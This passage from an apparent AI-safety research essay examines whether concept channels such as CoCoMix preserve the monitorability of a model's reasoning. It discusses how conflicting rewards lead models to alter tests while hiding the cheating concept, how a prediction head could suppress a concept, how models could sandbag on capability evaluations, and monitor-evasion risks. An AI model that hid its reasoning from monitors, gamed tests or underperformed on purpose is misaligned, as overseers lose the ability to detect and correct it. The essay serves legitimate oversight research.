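Whether a reward for written reasoning harms monitoring depends largely on whether it conflicts with the reward for results. For example, a model might earn a reward when its code passes the tests and a penalty when its reasoning mentions cheating. If cheating is the easiest way to pass, the two conflict, and the model can get the most reward by cheating without mentioning it. If the developer instead rewards the model for reasoning in capital letters, there is no conflict, because the model can still write in capitals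 that it is going to cheat. If the developer rewards sound reasoning steps, both rewards favour the same computation.

Researchers tested this distinction in 2026 on two tasks, planting backdoors in code and tracking coin flips. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they didn't. Conflicting rewards were also harder to train on, which may explain why some earlier models' reasoning stayed readable under training pressure.

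The same analysis applies to a concept penalty. In this invented example, passing the tests earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time, and "altering a check" has a score of 0.8 when the channel reveals it. The penalty is this score times a weight.

| Behaviour | Average reward, weight 0.5 | Average reward, weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Alters the test, and the concept is active | 0.6 | −0.6 |
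| Alters the test, and the concept is inactive | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Hidden cheating earns the most whether the penalty is small or large. If the penalty is small, visible cheating also earns more than honesty. A large penalty makes visible cheating earn less than honesty, so training might still succeed if the agent learned to work honestly before it learned to hide the concept.

Hiding a concept may also be easier than hiding written reasoning. On a difficult task, a model needs its text as working memory, so it performs worse if it leaves steps out. A CoCoMix model would lose little performance by hiding a concept. Its prediction head computes each concept's score from the hidden state, and training could lower one score by adjusting a few of the head's weights. The hidden state would still pass to the next layer unchanged.

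A developer who wants to use the channel for monitoring should therefore keep the monitor's verdicts out of the reward. This removes the direct pressure on the channel, but some indirect pressure remains. Schulz (2025) points out in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* that developers who use a monitor to find and fix problems will tend to leave behind the problems it can't detect. Penalties on a model's final output can also affect its reasoning, since the same weights produce both. Either effect could also occur in a concept channel. Continuing to train the channel on accurate labels might help the concepts keep their meaning and would not create the same conflict.

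### How would a channel fit into a safety case?

A safety case sets out the reasons to believe that an AI system probably won't cause a catastrophe. Schulz proposes one in which the developer first shows that the model can't cause a catastrophe without written reasoning, and then that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that made one possible. The text only has to reveal the dangerous reasoning that the model can't do without writing it down, not everything the model computes.

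A concept channel would affect both parts. The developer would have to test the model's dangerous abilities with the channel on and written reasoning off, since the channel might help the model do more without text. Such a test can overestimate what the model can do without written reasoning if the model works its reasoning into its answer. It can also underestimate this, for instance if the model underperforms on purpose or the test takes away extra positions. Schulz cites evidence that meaningless filler tokens can help a model compute, so a test of CoCoMix should leave its inserted vectors in place.

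The concept list could support a text monitor if used alongside the written reasoning, but an empty list wouldn't be evidence of safety, because dangerous reasoning could bypass CoCoMix's channel.

Schulz also considers models whose reasoning nobody can read and proposes that a separate model translate it. The translator would run only when someone needed to monitor the model, so the reasoning could stay short and fast the rest of the time. Developers would train the translator outside the process that rewards the reasoning model for results, which would shield it from most of the pressure to hide things. Schulz regards ensuring that the translation is accurate and not merely plausible as an open problem. For a concept channel, the translator would need more than the list of concepts, because from "test, date, error, file edit" it could write a convincing story about either the honest agent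 or the dishonest one.

### Should developers avoid unreadable designs?

Korbak and colleagues want developers to weigh monitorability before they adopt a new architecture, but they don't ask for an absolute rule. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might return to an earlier version of the model. If direct training on the reasoning made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor, they think a developer might reasonably accept the loss. They also warn that a firm commitment to preserve written reasoning in its current form could rule out better safety methods.

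Some researchers go further and want to ban recurrent architectures, including looped models, because these allow open-ended computation without any text. Critics reply that text was never a complete record, since an ordinary model already does a great deal of computation before each token. Overseers will need tools for reading internal states with or without a ban. Relying on the fact that current models aren't very good at hiding their reasoning is also risky, because models are improving quickly.

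The critics are right that a ban wouldn't make text sufficient for monitoring, but it could still be a useful temporary measure while the tools for reading internal states remain unreliable. Recurrence is a crude criterion, though, because a ban would cover a model that runs 22 layers twice and allow an ordinary one with 200 layers, which can do far more computation between tokens. Wang and colleagues also found no evidence that looped models are systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. A limit on serial depth would address the concern better, since it would restrict Coconut when it uses many latent vectors but not CoCoMix.

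The proposals from Korbak and colleagues and from Schulz are only recommendations. Schulz raises the possibility that government pressure or legislation might keep developers from using designs that are harder to make safe. Neither work reviews existing rules, so it is still necessary to check whether any law, code of practice or company policy already restricts unreadable reasoning.

### An experiment that could settle the question

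Researchers could train three models on the same text: one with a concept channel, one without, and one with the same channel but no concept labels. The third would show whether the extra vectors alone change how much a model writes. All three would be taught to reason in writing before they answer, and would then go through the same reinforcement learning, with rewards only for results.

The comparison needs to be made both with equal amounts of training text, to show the total effect of adding a channel, and with equal capability, to show whether the channel itself matters or only the capability it adds.

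The test tasks should include impossible coding problems, like those Guan and colleagues used, and problems where the user has asked for a change to the tests. One monitor would judge every run from the actions alone, then from the actions with the written reasoning, with the concepts, and with both. For the ordinary model, the monitor should also get a list of concepts from the J-lens or an SAE, because the channel is only worth building if it reveals more than those tools do. The researchers would also record how many tokens each model writes per solved problem and how many problems it can solve without writing.

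| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The concepts improve a monitor that already reads the text, and both models write equally revealing text | The channel is a useful second signal |
| The concepts help, but the model with the channel writes less revealing text | The channel is worthwhile only if its complete trace still beats the ordinary model's |
| A J-lens or SAE list from the ordinary model works equally well | Monitoring gives no reason to add a channel |
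| The concepts alone help as much as the text alone | There is a first case for replacing written reasoning |

The researchers would need about 900 runs with cheating from each model to detect, by the usual statistical standards, an improvement from 80% to 85% in the share of cheating that a monitor catches. They should also train each model more than once, since two training runs of the same design can differ. They could then train some copies further with a penalty on the cheating concept, to see whether the models stop cheating or the concept just stops registering it.

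The models would have to be capable enough to write useful reasoning and to cheat, which probably means several billion parameters, more than any CoCoMix model Tack and colleagues trained. Adding a channel to an existing open model and training it further would take less compute. However, Madsen and colleagues argue that such constraints work best while a model is first forming its representations, so if the added channel failed, one present from the start of training might still work.
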